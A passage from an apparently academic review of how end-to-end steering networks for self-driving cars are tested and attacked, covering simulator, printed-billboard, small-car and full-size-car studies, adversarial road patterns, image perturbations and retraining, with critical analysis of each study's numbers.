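Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct comparison in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. They tested two of the Udacity entries, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 random scenarios generated in the commercial simulator PreScan, some with rain, snow or fog. For each scenario, they measured the network's error on a fixed sequence of simulated images, then let the network steer. A network passed the image test if its mean absolute error stayed below 0.1, which they interpret as 2.5 degrees, and passed the driving test if the car stayed within about a meter of the lane center.

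Autumn passed both tests in 4 scenarios, failed both in 24, and passed only the image test in 22. For Chauffeur, the numbers were 9, 24 and 17. The two kinds of test disagreed in 44 percent of the scenarios for Autumn and 34 percent for Chauffeur, and in every disagreement the network passed the image test but failed the driving test. In one scenario, the error never exceeded one degree in any image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 meters off center. According to the drift formula, the car assumed earlier would drift that far in only 22 meters if the one-degree error were at the front wheels and always in the same direction.

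The exact percentages mean little because the image test used a loose limit. A constant error of 2.5 degrees at the front wheels would move the same car 1.5 meters off center within 14 meters of driving. With a stricter limit, the image test would have missed fewer failures. Ul Haq and colleagues report that a limit of 0.05 changes the counts but not the conclusion.

Autumn failed 46 of the 50 drives and Chauffeur failed 41, so the image tests had few chances to predict a failure that didn't happen. If the test results were unrelated to the driving, there would be about a 6 percent chance that none of Autumn's four successful drives followed a failed image test. For Chauffeur's nine successful drives, the chance is about 0.1 percent, so the pattern is probably real. Large errors on images seem to predict bad driving, but a car can still drive badly when its errors are small.

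Autumn predicted steering angles more accurately than Chauffeur on Udacity's test images, but Chauffeur kept its lane in more of the simulated drives. On the test images, Ul Haq and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.049 for Autumn, about as good as the contest winner's, and 0.092 for Chauffeur.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a new metric for recorded data and says it is still unclear whether current evaluation practice reflects driving on the road. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) found that on a full-size car, too, error on recorded images was only a limited guide to failures.

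### Black lines on the road

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator and searched for patterns that made a car crash. Their main target was a network supplied with CARLA and trained by imitation to control steering, throttle and brakes. The lines are easy to see, but they look like skid marks or traces of roadwork, and a human driver would have no trouble ignoring them.

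A single line can vary in position and angle, so a pattern of two independent lines has four adjustable properties. The attackers can't use gradients to find the best pattern, because the result depends on how the simulated car moves, so they have to try patterns one by one. Each run takes 20 to 40 seconds, and a full grid of two-line patterns would need 12,960 runs.

Boloor and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimization. This method fits a statistical model to the completed runs, and the model predicts the score of each untried pattern and how uncertain that prediction is. The next run uses the pattern with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far. Each search began with 400 random patterns and continued with 600 chosen this way.

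The search also needs a score that rises gradually, because "crash" or "no crash" gives no hint of which patterns come close. The team compared three scores:

- the sum of all steering angles, which is large when the car steers persistently to one side
- the distance between the car's path and its path without the lines
- the sum of the absolute differences between the steering angles with and without the lines

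The table gives the percentage of the 600 guided runs in which the car entered the opposite lane and the percentage in which it collided with something. A run can count toward both.

| Score | Left bend: opposite lane | Left bend: collision | Straight: opposite lane | Straight: collision | Right bend: opposite lane | Right bend: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of angles | 81.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 24.5 | 9.5 |
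| Distance between paths | 35.4 | 0 | 76.2 | 2.5 | 40.2 | 24.0 |
| Differences in angle | 99.8 | 0 | 77.3 | 7.5 | 100 | 95.2 |

The sum of angles did so badly on the straight road because of feedback. When the lines made the car veer to one side, the network steered back, and the opposite angles cancelled in the sum. A car that had left its lane could therefore score about the same as one that had driven normally. Absolute differences don't cancel, so they could be used to find patterns that worked.

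A high percentage here means that harmful patterns exist and that the search can find many of them. It doesn't measure the chance that a random black line causes a crash, because the search is designed to concentrate on patterns similar to those that have already worked. The team also chose scenarios in which the car drove almost faultlessly when there were no lines.

Right bends were by far the most dangerous. Visualizations of the network's internal activity suggested that it steered sharply left because it responded to the lines partly as it did to a curb or barrier in left turns. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it separately.

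Making the car follow a route the attacker chose was much harder than making it crash. At intersections, the team tried to make the car take a different exit without breaking any traffic rule. The success rate was 25.9 percent for making the car go straight instead of turning right, 1.4 percent for making it turn left instead of right, and zero for making it turn left instead of going straight.

### A perturbation that accounts for the car's new position

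Von Stein and colleagues point out that a pattern computed from images of the normal route becomes less effective the further it pushes the car from that route, because the attacker computed it for positions the car has left. In their simulated drives, such patterns often pushed the car aside briefly before it recovered.

Their method, DeepManeuver, computes the pattern while the car drives. The pattern appears on a roadside billboard in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. After each step of the simulation, the software adds the newest camera image to its collection and adjusts the pattern $\eta$ to minimize

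$$L_1\bigl(f(x_n+\eta),\,\psi^*\bigr) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} L_2\bigl(f(x_t+\eta),\,\psi_t\bigr)$$

Here $x_n$ is the newest image, $\psi^*$ is the steering the attacker wants now, and $\psi_t$ is the steering the car carried out at an earlier step $t$. The first term pushes the car toward the attacker's goal, and the second preserves the pattern's earlier effects. The second term is necessary because the finished billboard will show the same pattern from the start, so a pattern that works only at the end would never bring the car to the right place.

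Von Stein and colleagues tested DeepManeuver on a reimplementation of DAVE-2 trained on 82,193 images from the simulator. They tried to force the car off the road to the left or right, on a straight road and in bends to either side, using billboard patterns of 25, 100 and 225 cells. For each combination they computed 50 patterns and drove past each one ten times. DeepManeuver's success rate was on average 20.7 percentage points higher than that of their reimplementation of DeepBillboard, an earlier method that uses images from the normal route.

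Much of this gain came from DeepManeuver's other improvements. The team also tested DeepBillboard with some of them, mainly random noise added to the images during the search and a second set of images from the normal route. Averaged over the published results, the success rate was 26.1 percent for DeepBillboard, 38.3 percent for the improved version and 46.9 percent for DeepManeuver. Accounting for the car's new positions thus added at most about 9 percentage points.

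Success rates also varied widely around the average. When the goal was to push the car left off a straight road, DeepManeuver succeeded in 21 to 30 percent of runs and DeepBillboard in less than 1 percent. On the same road, every method pushed the car off to the right in at least 88 percent of runs. Von Stein and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, which contained more right turns than left turns. In one setting, where the finest pattern was used to force a left turn in a right-hand bend, DeepManeuver did worse than DeepBillboard, succeeding in 3.4 percent of runs compared with 17.6 percent.

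DeepManeuver can also aim for a sequence of positions, for example to make the car change lanes, cut a corner or hit the billboard. It succeeded at least 52 percent of the time in these tests.

### Noise, fog and shifted images during a drive

The corruptions that DeepTest applied to stored images, such as fog and blur, can also be applied to camera images while a network is driving. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) built a software library, PerturbationDrive, that intercepts each simulated camera image, alters it and passes it to the network. They report the results in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. The software has to be fast because the delay from a slow corruption could itself make the car crash. The team left out one kind of blur because it took 96 milliseconds per image, almost three times the limit.

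The networks tested were modeled on DAVE-2 but had three convolutional layers instead of five and a second output for the throttle. One drove in Udacity's simulator and the other in a simulator of the Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car. Both completed all ten test roads without perturbations. They then drove the same roads with each perturbation at five strengths, or 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. The table shows some of the success rates.

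| Corruption | Udacity simulator | Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Changed brightness | 92% | 96% |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Swapped or inverted colors | 24% | 82% |
| Shifted image | 20% | 64% |
| Changed contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Stronger color saturation | 68% | 46% |

Some of the results in Udacity's simulator fit the argument about persistence. Noise that changes from frame to frame should cause steering errors in changing directions. In the drives with Gaussian noise, the car left its lane only twice and ran out of time five times. When it finished, it had swayed more, with a jitter score of 44.8 percent compared with 2.8 percent without noise. Fog and shifts affect successive images in a similar way, so the steering errors they cause are more likely to be in the same direction. In fog, all 23 failures were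 departures from the lane.

The strengths are not comparable between corruptions, however, because the team set each maximum just below the point where a person could no longer understand the scene. A result that fog is worse than noise means only that it is worse at strengths people judged to be readable.

The two simulators also differ in which corruptions are dangerous. Across the 33 rows of the published results, the correlation between the two success rates is only about 0.35. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the cars move. Udacity's simulator calculates wheel friction, while the Donkey Car simulator moves the car directly according to the commands. But the two networks also had different training images and weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the simulator from that of the network.

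*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a later version of the library with weather effects that are more consistent over time. The library lays video clips of rain and snow over the camera image and simulates droplets that stick to the lens and slide down over successive frames. It can also search automatically for combinations of road shape, corruption and strength that produce a large cross-track error, which is the car's sideways distance from a reference path, here the lane center.

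To guide the search, Leonhard and colleagues ranked the corruptions by their effect in 2,450 scenarios on the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. A single ranking may suit neither simulator well, because their results agreed so little in the earlier study.

### What a crash in rendered images means

Most of these networks were trained and tested in the same simulator, so their crashes there are real failures rather than effects of unfamiliar rendered images. A network trained on photographs has different weights and may respond to different details. A lasting steering error can carry any car out of its lane, but a specific figure, such as the 95.2 percent collision rate in right bends, applies only to one network on CARLA's roads.

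Ul Haq and colleagues tested Autumn and Chauffeur in the PreScan simulator, but both networks were trained on Udacity's photographs, so a crash might mean only that the network worked poorly on rendered images. To check this, the team generated 100 simulated drives in sunny weather. For 92 of them, they found a stretch of Udacity's test recording with similar steering. They counted a pair as consistent if the network's mean absolute errors on the simulated images and on the photographs differed by no more than 0.1. For Autumn, 96.7 percent of the pairs were consistent, compared with 68.5 percent for Chauffeur.

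Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones, which seems too generous. Chauffeur's mean absolute error on Udacity's photographs was 0.055, but its error on simulated images differed from its error on real ones by an average of 0.079. In every inconsistent pair, the error was larger on the simulated images, so some of Chauffeur's 41 failed drives may be due to the rendering. Autumn's average difference was smaller, at 0.027. They suggest that converting the images to optical flow removes much of the texture that distinguishes rendered images from photographs.

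More realistic images are the obvious remedy. Simulators that run in real time have to simplify how light travels, as *NeuralSRender* (2026) explains. Its method feeds the simulator's data on shapes and materials into a video diffusion model, which produces realistic video of the same scene. *Cam2Sim* (2026) instead turns recordings of real streets into CARLA scenes in which a camera-based network can drive. It renders them with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, colored blobs fitted to photographs.

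*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares simulation with tests that involve a physical vehicle, and concludes that simulation is indispensable but not enough alone. It describes generated images as a promising way to make simulation look more realistic, but warns that they can contain artifacts or invented objects and take longer to produce. Artifacts are a particular concern for steering networks because NVIDIA's network learned to use faint ones in a simulator made from real video. The study used a small-scale car on simple tracks, and its simulator was not fully photorealistic, so the gap between simulation and reality might be smaller with a better simulator.

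Even with perfect images, a simulated car would move differently from a real one. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), the same command produces substantially different motion in the two cars because they differ in wheelbase, steering ratio, tire grip and the delay before the steering responds. If the simulated car has 2.5 meters between its axles and the real one has 2.8, the same front-wheel angle gives the simulated car's path 12 percent more curvature. At 20 meters per second, a car with a steering delay of 0.2 seconds travels 4 meters before a correction begins. To close this gap, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* favors hybrid tests, which combine simulation with a physical vehicle.

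## Tests with printed objects and real cars

Simulations use rendered images and simplified physics, which limits what they can show about real driving, so some researchers tested their perturbations in the physical world. In the first studies, researchers printed a pattern, filmed it from a passing car and ran the network on the video. In later studies, the network steered the vehicle, first small radio-controlled cars and then, in a study published in July 2026, a full-size car on a public street.

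### One billboard for a whole drive-by

A printed pattern faces difficulties that an attack on stored pixels avoids. It fills only part of the image, its size and angle change from frame to frame, and the printer and the light alter its colors. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, therefore computed a single billboard image for all the frames of a drive-by together. They looked for the pattern $\Delta$ that maximizes

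$$\sum_{i} L\bigl(f(x_i + p_i(\Delta)),\, A_i\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is one frame, $p_i$ places the billboard where it appears in that frame, $A_i$ is the reference steering angle and $L$ is the network's error.

The team first put up a single-color board with marked corners and drove past it at 10 mph along three slightly different paths. They used the corners to locate the board in every frame, and its color on video to measure how much the light and the camera had changed that color. For each frame, the algorithm calculated changes only to the billboard pixels with the most influence on the steering, so that changes from different frames would rarely conflict. It kept changes that increased the total deviation and penalized colors that a printer can't produce.

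The printed board measured 6 by 4 feet. A driver passed it at 20 mph on a straight campus road while a camera filmed the last 100 feet of the approach. The team ran one of its DAVE-2 variants on the video. The table compares the average steering deviation expected from the training videos with the deviation measured from the printed board.

| Light | Intended direction | Expected | Measured | Frames above 19.8° |
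|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny | right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk | left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk | right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy | left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy | right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

All six boards moved the steering in the intended direction, which is the study's most convincing result. The printed boards achieved between 32 and 77 percent of the expected effect, and about half on average, although Zhou and colleagues write that the measured deviation was in many cases only slightly smaller than expected. The light doesn't explain the differences in any simple way, because of the two boards tested at dusk, one had the largest effect and the other had the second smallest.

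Across the six tests, 268 of 900 frames exceeded 19.8 degrees. If each test had about the same number of frames, which fits the percentages, more than half of the 268 came from the left-steering board at dusk.

The 19.8-degree threshold also corresponds to a smaller deviation than the team calculated. They chose it as the error that would put a car one meter off its path within a third of a second at 20 mph. Their formula assumes that the whole car immediately travels in the direction of the steering angle, but a real car turns gradually. With the dimensions assumed earlier, the car would be about 56 centimeters off its path if the angle is measured at the front wheels, or about 4 centimeters if it is measured at the steering wheel, as their description of the training labels suggests.

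How long a deviation lasts matters more than the threshold. Even the smallest average deviation, 4.9 degrees at the steering wheel, would carry the same car about 90 centimeters sideways if it lasted the whole 100 feet uncorrected. The real figure would be lower because the deviation tended to grow as the board filled more of the image, by which time the car had little distance left to drift.

The test could not show whether the network would have corrected its course, because a person drove the car and the video shows the road from that person's path. The team had no self-driving car and acknowledged that a real test would need one. To compensate, they included some deliberately off-course driving in the videos they used to compute the pattern. In von Stein and colleagues' simulated drives, patterns computed from the normal route often pushed the car aside only briefly before it recovered.

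The comparison was with a blank white board, so the test also doesn't show how much an ordinary colorful advertisement would have moved the steering. *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) included ordinary signs in its comparison. The researchers used a generative network to alter an Apple sign and a McDonald's sign so subtly that they still looked like the originals. They printed the altered signs, the originals and a sign with random noise, and filmed them from a car passing at 20 mph. With their version of DAVE-2, adapted to process 20-frame clips, the largest steering error was 1.6 degrees for the original sign, 1.0 for random noise and 13.6 for the altered sign. The effect therefore came from the specific pattern and not just from the presence of a sign by the road.

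The paper's introduction gives 19.17 degrees as an average steering error, but this is the error in only the last frame before the car passed the McDonald's sign. Over all 20 frames, the published values average 4.8 degrees for that sign and 7.2 for the Apple sign. In the first nine frames, the McDonald's sign changed the steering angle by no more than 2.5 degrees.

Kong and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to closed-loop driving. A person drove toward the sign at 5 mph and copied the network's calculated steering error by hand, holding each value for one second. With the computed sign, the car reached the curb after ten seconds, 1.5 meters off its path. It strayed 0.47 meters with the original sign and 0.29 meters with random noise, and stayed on the road both times. But the driver changed the steering only once every 2.2 meters. At 20 mph and 20 frames per second, a network would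 get a new image every 45 centimeters and would have more chances to correct its course.

### Small cars on indoor tracks

Researchers can let a network steer a small car at little risk. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a Donkey Car, one sixteenth the size of a real car, on an indoor track 11 meters long and 52 centimeters wide. They also built a simulated copy of the car and track. They trained one version each of DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch on images from the physical track and another on images from the simulated track. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

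The networks then drove one lap with each of 19 image corruptions, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, at five strengths. They also drove 12 laps each with universal adversarial perturbations, which software added to every camera image. The table shows how many laps they completed without leaving the track, and how many corrupted laps ended with the car off the track and unable to return.

| Network | Clean laps of 95, simulated | Clean laps of 95, physical | Lost the track, simulated | Lost the track, physical | Clean adversarial laps of 12, simulated | Clean adversarial laps of 12, physical |
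|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 38 | 29 | 41 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 32 | 27 | 46 | 66 | 4 | 12 |
| Epoch | 18 | 23 | 65 | 68 | 0 | 2 |

Stocco and colleagues conclude that corruptions cause more failures, and more serious ones, on the physical car than in simulation. The claim that the failures are more serious is better supported. The three networks together completed 88 of 285 corrupted laps cleanly in simulation and 79 on the real track, a small difference, and Epoch did slightly better on the real track. But the simulated car left the track without recovering 152 times, and the physical car did so 191 times. DAVE-2 was especially sensitive to brightness, contrast and color saturation on the real track, where it completed 1 of 15 laps with these changes, compared with 7 in simulation.

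Adversarial perturbations were generally less effective in the physical tests than in simulation. The team suggests that sensor noise and the greater variability of real images weaken the perturbations. This is plausible, but the physical and simulated networks also had different weights, which may have contributed to the difference. DAVE-2 failed all 12 laps in both settings, so using real camera images does not reliably protect against these attacks.

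In the same study, measuring only the steering would have missed a difference between simulation and reality. During normal laps, the steering angles in the two had statistically indistinguishable distributions, but the cars' positions on the track differed. The physical car followed a more jagged path with more frequent corrections. It had no positioning system, so a second network estimated its distance from the center line using the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimeters.

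*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* shows that simulated images, and not only simulated motion, can make simulation misleading. A DAVE-2 network trained on real images from one room had to steer a small car around obstacles. On the harder of two obstacle layouts, the network completed all five real drives and failed all five simulated ones. It also failed all five when the physical car moved around the track but the network received simulated images. It completed all five when it received real camera images with only the obstacles simulated.

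The results were reversed in a second, more cluttered room, where the network failed all three real drives and completed all three simulated ones. This was probably because the simulator did not reproduce the unfamiliar surroundings that made it fail in the real room.

Tests with small cars also provided the best evidence against the claim that errors on recorded images are a poor guide to driving. Ul Haq and colleagues had found many simulated drives in which the car left its lane although the network's average steering error on the images was small. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) suspected that averaging over the whole drive had hidden the errors that mattered. They measured the error only in the three seconds before the car left the track, and took the correct steering for each frame from the most similar labeled image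 of the same part of the track. Measured this way, large errors mostly coincided with driving failures, both in simulation and on the physical car.

Large errors usually preceded the failures, but this result doesn't show that a test on an ordinary recording would have predicted them. Stocco and colleagues had to know when the car failed to choose which three seconds to examine, and the images from those seconds came from the network's own drive. A developer who has only a recording of a human driver has neither the time of failure nor images from the network's drive.

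### Altering the camera images of a full-size car

In the 2026 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues let a network modeled on DAVE-2 steer a real Volkswagen Passat while software applied one perturbation at a time to the car's camera images. The researchers could therefore control each change exactly and still test the network in a closed loop, where its steering affects the images it receives next.

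The network has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The team trained it on 292,000 images recorded during 150 drives along the street where they later tested it. The street is a two-way public road 450 meters long, with three curves, no lane markings and no intersections. Parked cars partly block the right-hand lane, so the network had to steer around them. The camera tests used a shorter route on the same street, with two turns, and the car always drove at 20 km/h.

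The perturbations came from the PerturbationDrive library, which Lambertenghi's group had earlier used in simulators. They include noise, blur, weather and lighting effects, distortions, overlaid patterns and color changes, each at five strengths. The team began with the highest strength and moved to a lower one only after a failure, which saved a lot of driving. This procedure works only if weaker versions of a harmless perturbation are also harmless, which isn't always true. On recorded images, for example, a perturbation that outlines objects had less effect as its strength increased. The car completed the route with this perturbation at the highest strength, so the team never tested the lower ones on the road.

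Applying each perturbation also had to take less than 33 milliseconds, the time between frames at 30 frames per second. Five perturbations exceeded this limit, including rain, which took 40 milliseconds on average, and fog, which took 288, long enough for the car to travel 1.6 meters. The road tests therefore include simulated raindrops, snow and smoke, but not fog or falling rain.

The team sorted failures into five types:

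- erratic start, in which the steering swings so much that the test can't begin
- understeer, in which the car turns too little in a bend and drifts outward
- oversteer, in which it turns too sharply
- road departure on a straight section, after small errors have built up
- collision with a fixed obstacle, such as a parked car

### What the recorded images showed

Before the road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues applied every perturbation to a recording of 3,840 images and compared the network's output with its output on the unaltered images. The MSE therefore measures how much the perturbation changed the steering, rather than the network's error relative to a human driver. The outputs appear to be steering-wheel angles in radians, because the paper equates 3.14 with half a turn of the wheel. If so, an MSE of 1.0 corresponds to a typical deviation of 57 degrees at the wheel.

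By the paper's count, only 8 of 42 camera perturbations exceeded an average MSE of 1.0. Yet 41 of the 42 caused a momentary deviation of at least about a sixth of a steering-wheel turn, and 17 caused one of more than half a turn. (The paper counts 41 camera perturbations in its description and 42 in its results. The published results list 41, of which 40 exceed a sixth of a turn, so 42 is probably a mistake.)

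A peak that lasts only one frame would barely turn the car, but the average can be low even when the peak is large. Changing the white balance, for example, never raised the MSE above 0.03, but it moved the wheel by 61 degrees in at least one frame.

### What happened on the road

Of the 36 perturbations that were fast enough to use on the road, 15 made the car fail at the highest strength. The table shows a selection of the 36, ordered by average effect on the recorded images. The largest deviation is in degrees at the steering wheel.

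| Perturbation | Average MSE | Largest deviation | Result at highest strength | Highest strength completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 370° | erratic start | 1 |
| False color | 1.76 | 387° | collision | 2 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 367° | understeer | 2 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 217° | completed | 5 |
| Histogram equalization | 0.65 | 170° | completed | 5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 167° | oversteer | 2 |
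| Glass blur | 0.23 | 141° | oversteer | 2 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 168° | oversteer | 4 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 76° | collision | 4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 131° | completed | 5 |

The high-pass filter and raindrops show the clearest mismatch between steering error and driving outcome. With the high-pass filter, which keeps sharp edges and removes gradual changes in brightness, the average MSE was 0.10, a typical deviation of about 18 degrees at the wheel, but the car crashed after 96 percent of the route. With raindrops, the average MSE was 0.80, or about 51 degrees, but the car completed the route.

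One possible reason is that the recording covered the whole street, while the camera drives began 70 meters farther along. Some of the raindrops' effect may therefore come from a stretch that the car never drove. Feedback may also have helped. With raindrops, the steering was among the smoothest in the study, but the average cross-track error was 1.11 meters, larger than in most completed drives. This would fit a steady push to one side that the network partly corrected, so that the car settled off center instead of drifting farther, as in the earlier estimate.

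The collision under the high-pass filter is harder to interpret. The filter's MSE on the recording was the same at all five strengths, but the car failed at strength 5 and completed the route at strength 4. The team ran only one drive at each strength, so the difference could be chance. But the car completed the route at full strength under all nine perturbations with smaller average effects that the team tested on the road, so random failures can't have been very common. The collision also happened near the end of the route, where several other perturbations caused collisions.

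Failures also clustered elsewhere. Most erratic starts occurred at the beginning of the route by definition, but the oversteer and understeer failures were concentrated around the middle. Some cars that began to recover from a wide turn still drifted into parked cars. A perturbation's danger therefore depends partly on whether it disturbs the steering at a difficult spot, which an average over a recording can't show.

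With histogram equalization, which redistributes an image's brightness values, the car completed the route but had the least steady steering in the study and one of the largest average cross-track errors, 1.27 meters. Gaussian noise at full strength caused no failure, which is consistent with the gradient argument that random changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. Simulated snow didn't stop the car either, although in the group's earlier test in Udacity's simulator, a different network succeeded only 30 percent of the time in snow.

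### How well the recordings predicted failure

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the two kinds of test using Spearman's $\rho$, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. MSE on the recording had a correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64) and 0.50 with restless steering. Error on recorded images was therefore informative, but it could not replace driving tests.

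They also compared the five worst combinations of perturbation and strength in each ranking and found no overlap. This is weak evidence that prediction failed. Each combination was apparently driven only once, so its failure rate is either 0 or 100 percent. The 36 failed combinations in the published outcomes are therefore tied for worst, and any choice of five among them is arbitrary.

Eight perturbations had an average MSE above 1.0 on the recording. Two of them were too slow to test on the road, and the other six all made the car fail at full strength. Of the 30 road-tested perturbations with a lower MSE, nine made it fail. Testing on the recording alone would have correctly identified the most disruptive perturbations but missed the failures caused by JPEG compression, glass blur, pixelation and several others. Ul Haq and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a simulator.

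JPEG compression, which ordinary software uses to make image files smaller, made the car oversteer at the paper's three highest strengths. These strengths may be higher than any manufacturer would choose, but the result is a reason to test a network with the same compression that the finished car will use.

### The same street with a laser scanner

The study also tested a modular system on the same car. This system uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, to detect obstacles as clusters of points. Separate software then plans a path on a map and controls the steering. The team applied 31 perturbations to the laser data, at three strengths each, and excluded 11 that could take longer than 200 milliseconds.

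Sixteen of the remaining 20 made the car fail in at least one drive, mostly through collisions. The system never had an erratic start, presumably because its planner follows a map instead of converting each sensor reading directly into steering. Its average detection rate was again only a limited predictor of how well the car drove. The correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40, lower than the 0.56 for the camera network. With noise added only to the points on detected vehicles, the system kept about 94 percent of its detections on the recording, but the car failed at every noise strength.

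Averages seem to hide the same kind of problem here as with the camera. During drives, parked cars briefly vanished from the system's detections. Even if the system detects a vehicle in 95 percent of frames, the other 5 percent are dangerous if they come just as the car has to steer around it. The modular system's higher share of failures doesn't show that it is less robust, because the strengths of camera and laser perturbations can't be compared on a common scale, and the two systems drove different routes.

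### One street, one car and few repeats

The main weakness of the 2026 study is the small number of drives. Its perturbation tests comprised 119 drives for both systems together, enough for only about one per combination. Without perturbations, the camera network completed all three of its reported drives along the full street. Even a network that failed on a quarter of its drives would complete three out of three about 42 percent of the time, so these drives give little information about how often the network fails without perturbations.

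The team trained and tested the network on the same street. They recorded the training data in autumn and tested in winter, after the parked cars had moved, so the network could not simply repeat a memorized path. It could still have learned to steer partly by particular buildings or trees, as PilotNet probably did with the fences and banners at its Las Vegas demonstration. A perturbation might then cause a failure by hiding a landmark that a network trained on many roads would not need.

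At 20 km/h, the car also had more time to recover than it would have on most roads. The distance that a steering error moves the car sideways in a given time grows with the square of the speed, so it would be about six times as large at 50 km/h. But the study's failure rates can't simply be scaled up, because a network trained for faster roads would make different errors.

A digital effect may differ from the real condition it imitates. The car completed its route with simulated raindrops at full strength, but the original network failed all three drives with real raindrops in the study's separate retraining experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because those three drives covered the whole street and took place under different conditions.

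## Training and monitoring against perturbations

A developer can make a steering network less sensitive by changing its training or design, or can add software that checks the images or adjusts the network while the car is driving. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on recorded images or in simulators, but they have tested one, training on artificially perturbed images, in a full-size car.

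### Training on perturbed images

The simplest remedy is to add perturbed copies of the training images, each with the steering label of the original. The gradient argument shows why this should help. If a perturbation $\eta$ is small, random and zero on average, the expected squared error on a perturbed image is about

$$\bigl(f(x)-y\bigr)^2 + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i g_i\,\eta_i\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

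The first term is the ordinary training error. The second is large if the output changes steeply in the directions in which the perturbations move the image, so training reduces the steepness in those directions. It has little effect on the steepness in other directions, which is why training on random noise barely protected a digit classifier against adversarial images. Fog and rain change an image too much for the formula to be accurate, but training on them is also likely to give little protection against other kinds of perturbation.

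Tian and colleagues added fog and rain to images from a Udacity recording that Epoch had not been trained on. They retrained Epoch with a random 66 percent of the altered images added to its training data, then tested it on the other 34 percent. The error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. On the unaltered versions of the test images, it fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The paper labels these figures MSE, but they are probably RMSEs, like its other error figures. If so, Epoch's original error in fog was not much lower than the 0.21 of a predictor that always steers straight.

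The random split makes the improvement look more general than it is. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, and if the team used every frame, the training set contained at least one direct neighbor with the same artificial weather for about 88 percent of the test images. After retraining, the error was also lower in rain than on the clear versions of the same scenes, which suggests that the network had partly memorized these particular images. A test on another road, with fog from different software, would have been more informative.

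A developer can train on especially harmful perturbations instead of random ones. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) generates fog designed to mislead a steering network and reports that training on the foggy images made the network significantly more robust. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proposed gradient-free adversarial training, which targets ordinary image corruptions instead of patterns computed from the network's gradients. *AutoJoin* (2022) trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from a perturbed one while it learns to steer, which encourages it to preserve information that the perturbation partly hides.

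### Artificial effects and real weather

In their road study, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested whether training on artificial perturbations prepares a network for real conditions. They roughly doubled the training set by adding one altered copy of each image, with a perturbation of random type and strength. They then fine-tuned their network, continuing its training from the existing weights. The original and fine-tuned networks took turns driving the full street, three times each in every condition. The table gives completed drives and average cross-track error. For the difficult conditions, the error covers only the part of the route that both networks completed.

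| Condition | Original: completed | Fine-tuned: completed | Original: cross-track error | Fine-tuned: cross-track error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.18 m | 1.02 m |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.84 m | 1.21 m |
| Mud on the windshield | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.78 m | 1.34 m |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.08 m | 1.12 m |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.74 m | 1.47 m |

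In the four difficult conditions, the fine-tuned network completed all 12 drives and the original completed one. If the networks were equally good and the drives independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 200,000 times. Drives in the same weather aren't fully independent, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Twelve successes still don't show that the network is safe, because a network with a 20 percent chance of failing each drive would complete 12 in a row about 7 percent of the time.

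The artificial effects were crude, but Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than realism, because a network that has seen many kinds of disturbance generalizes better. This may be because each perturbation removes some cues and leaves others, so the network does best by relying on cues that survive most of them, such as the edge of the road. The results on wet ground support this explanation best, because the training perturbations included raindrops, sun glare and splatter, which resemble three of the real conditions, but nothing that imitated a wet road surface.

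The extra training itself may also have contributed to the improvement. The fine-tuned network drove better even in normal conditions, with a third less steering jitter. The team did not test this by fine-tuning a third network for equally long on clean images.

Both networks were trained on the street where they were tested, so the fine-tuned one may have learned to recognize that street's buildings and parked cars through mud and glare. It might do no better than the original on an unfamiliar road. The retraining that Bojarski and colleagues did in Las Vegas has the same limitation.

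### Defenses against computed perturbations

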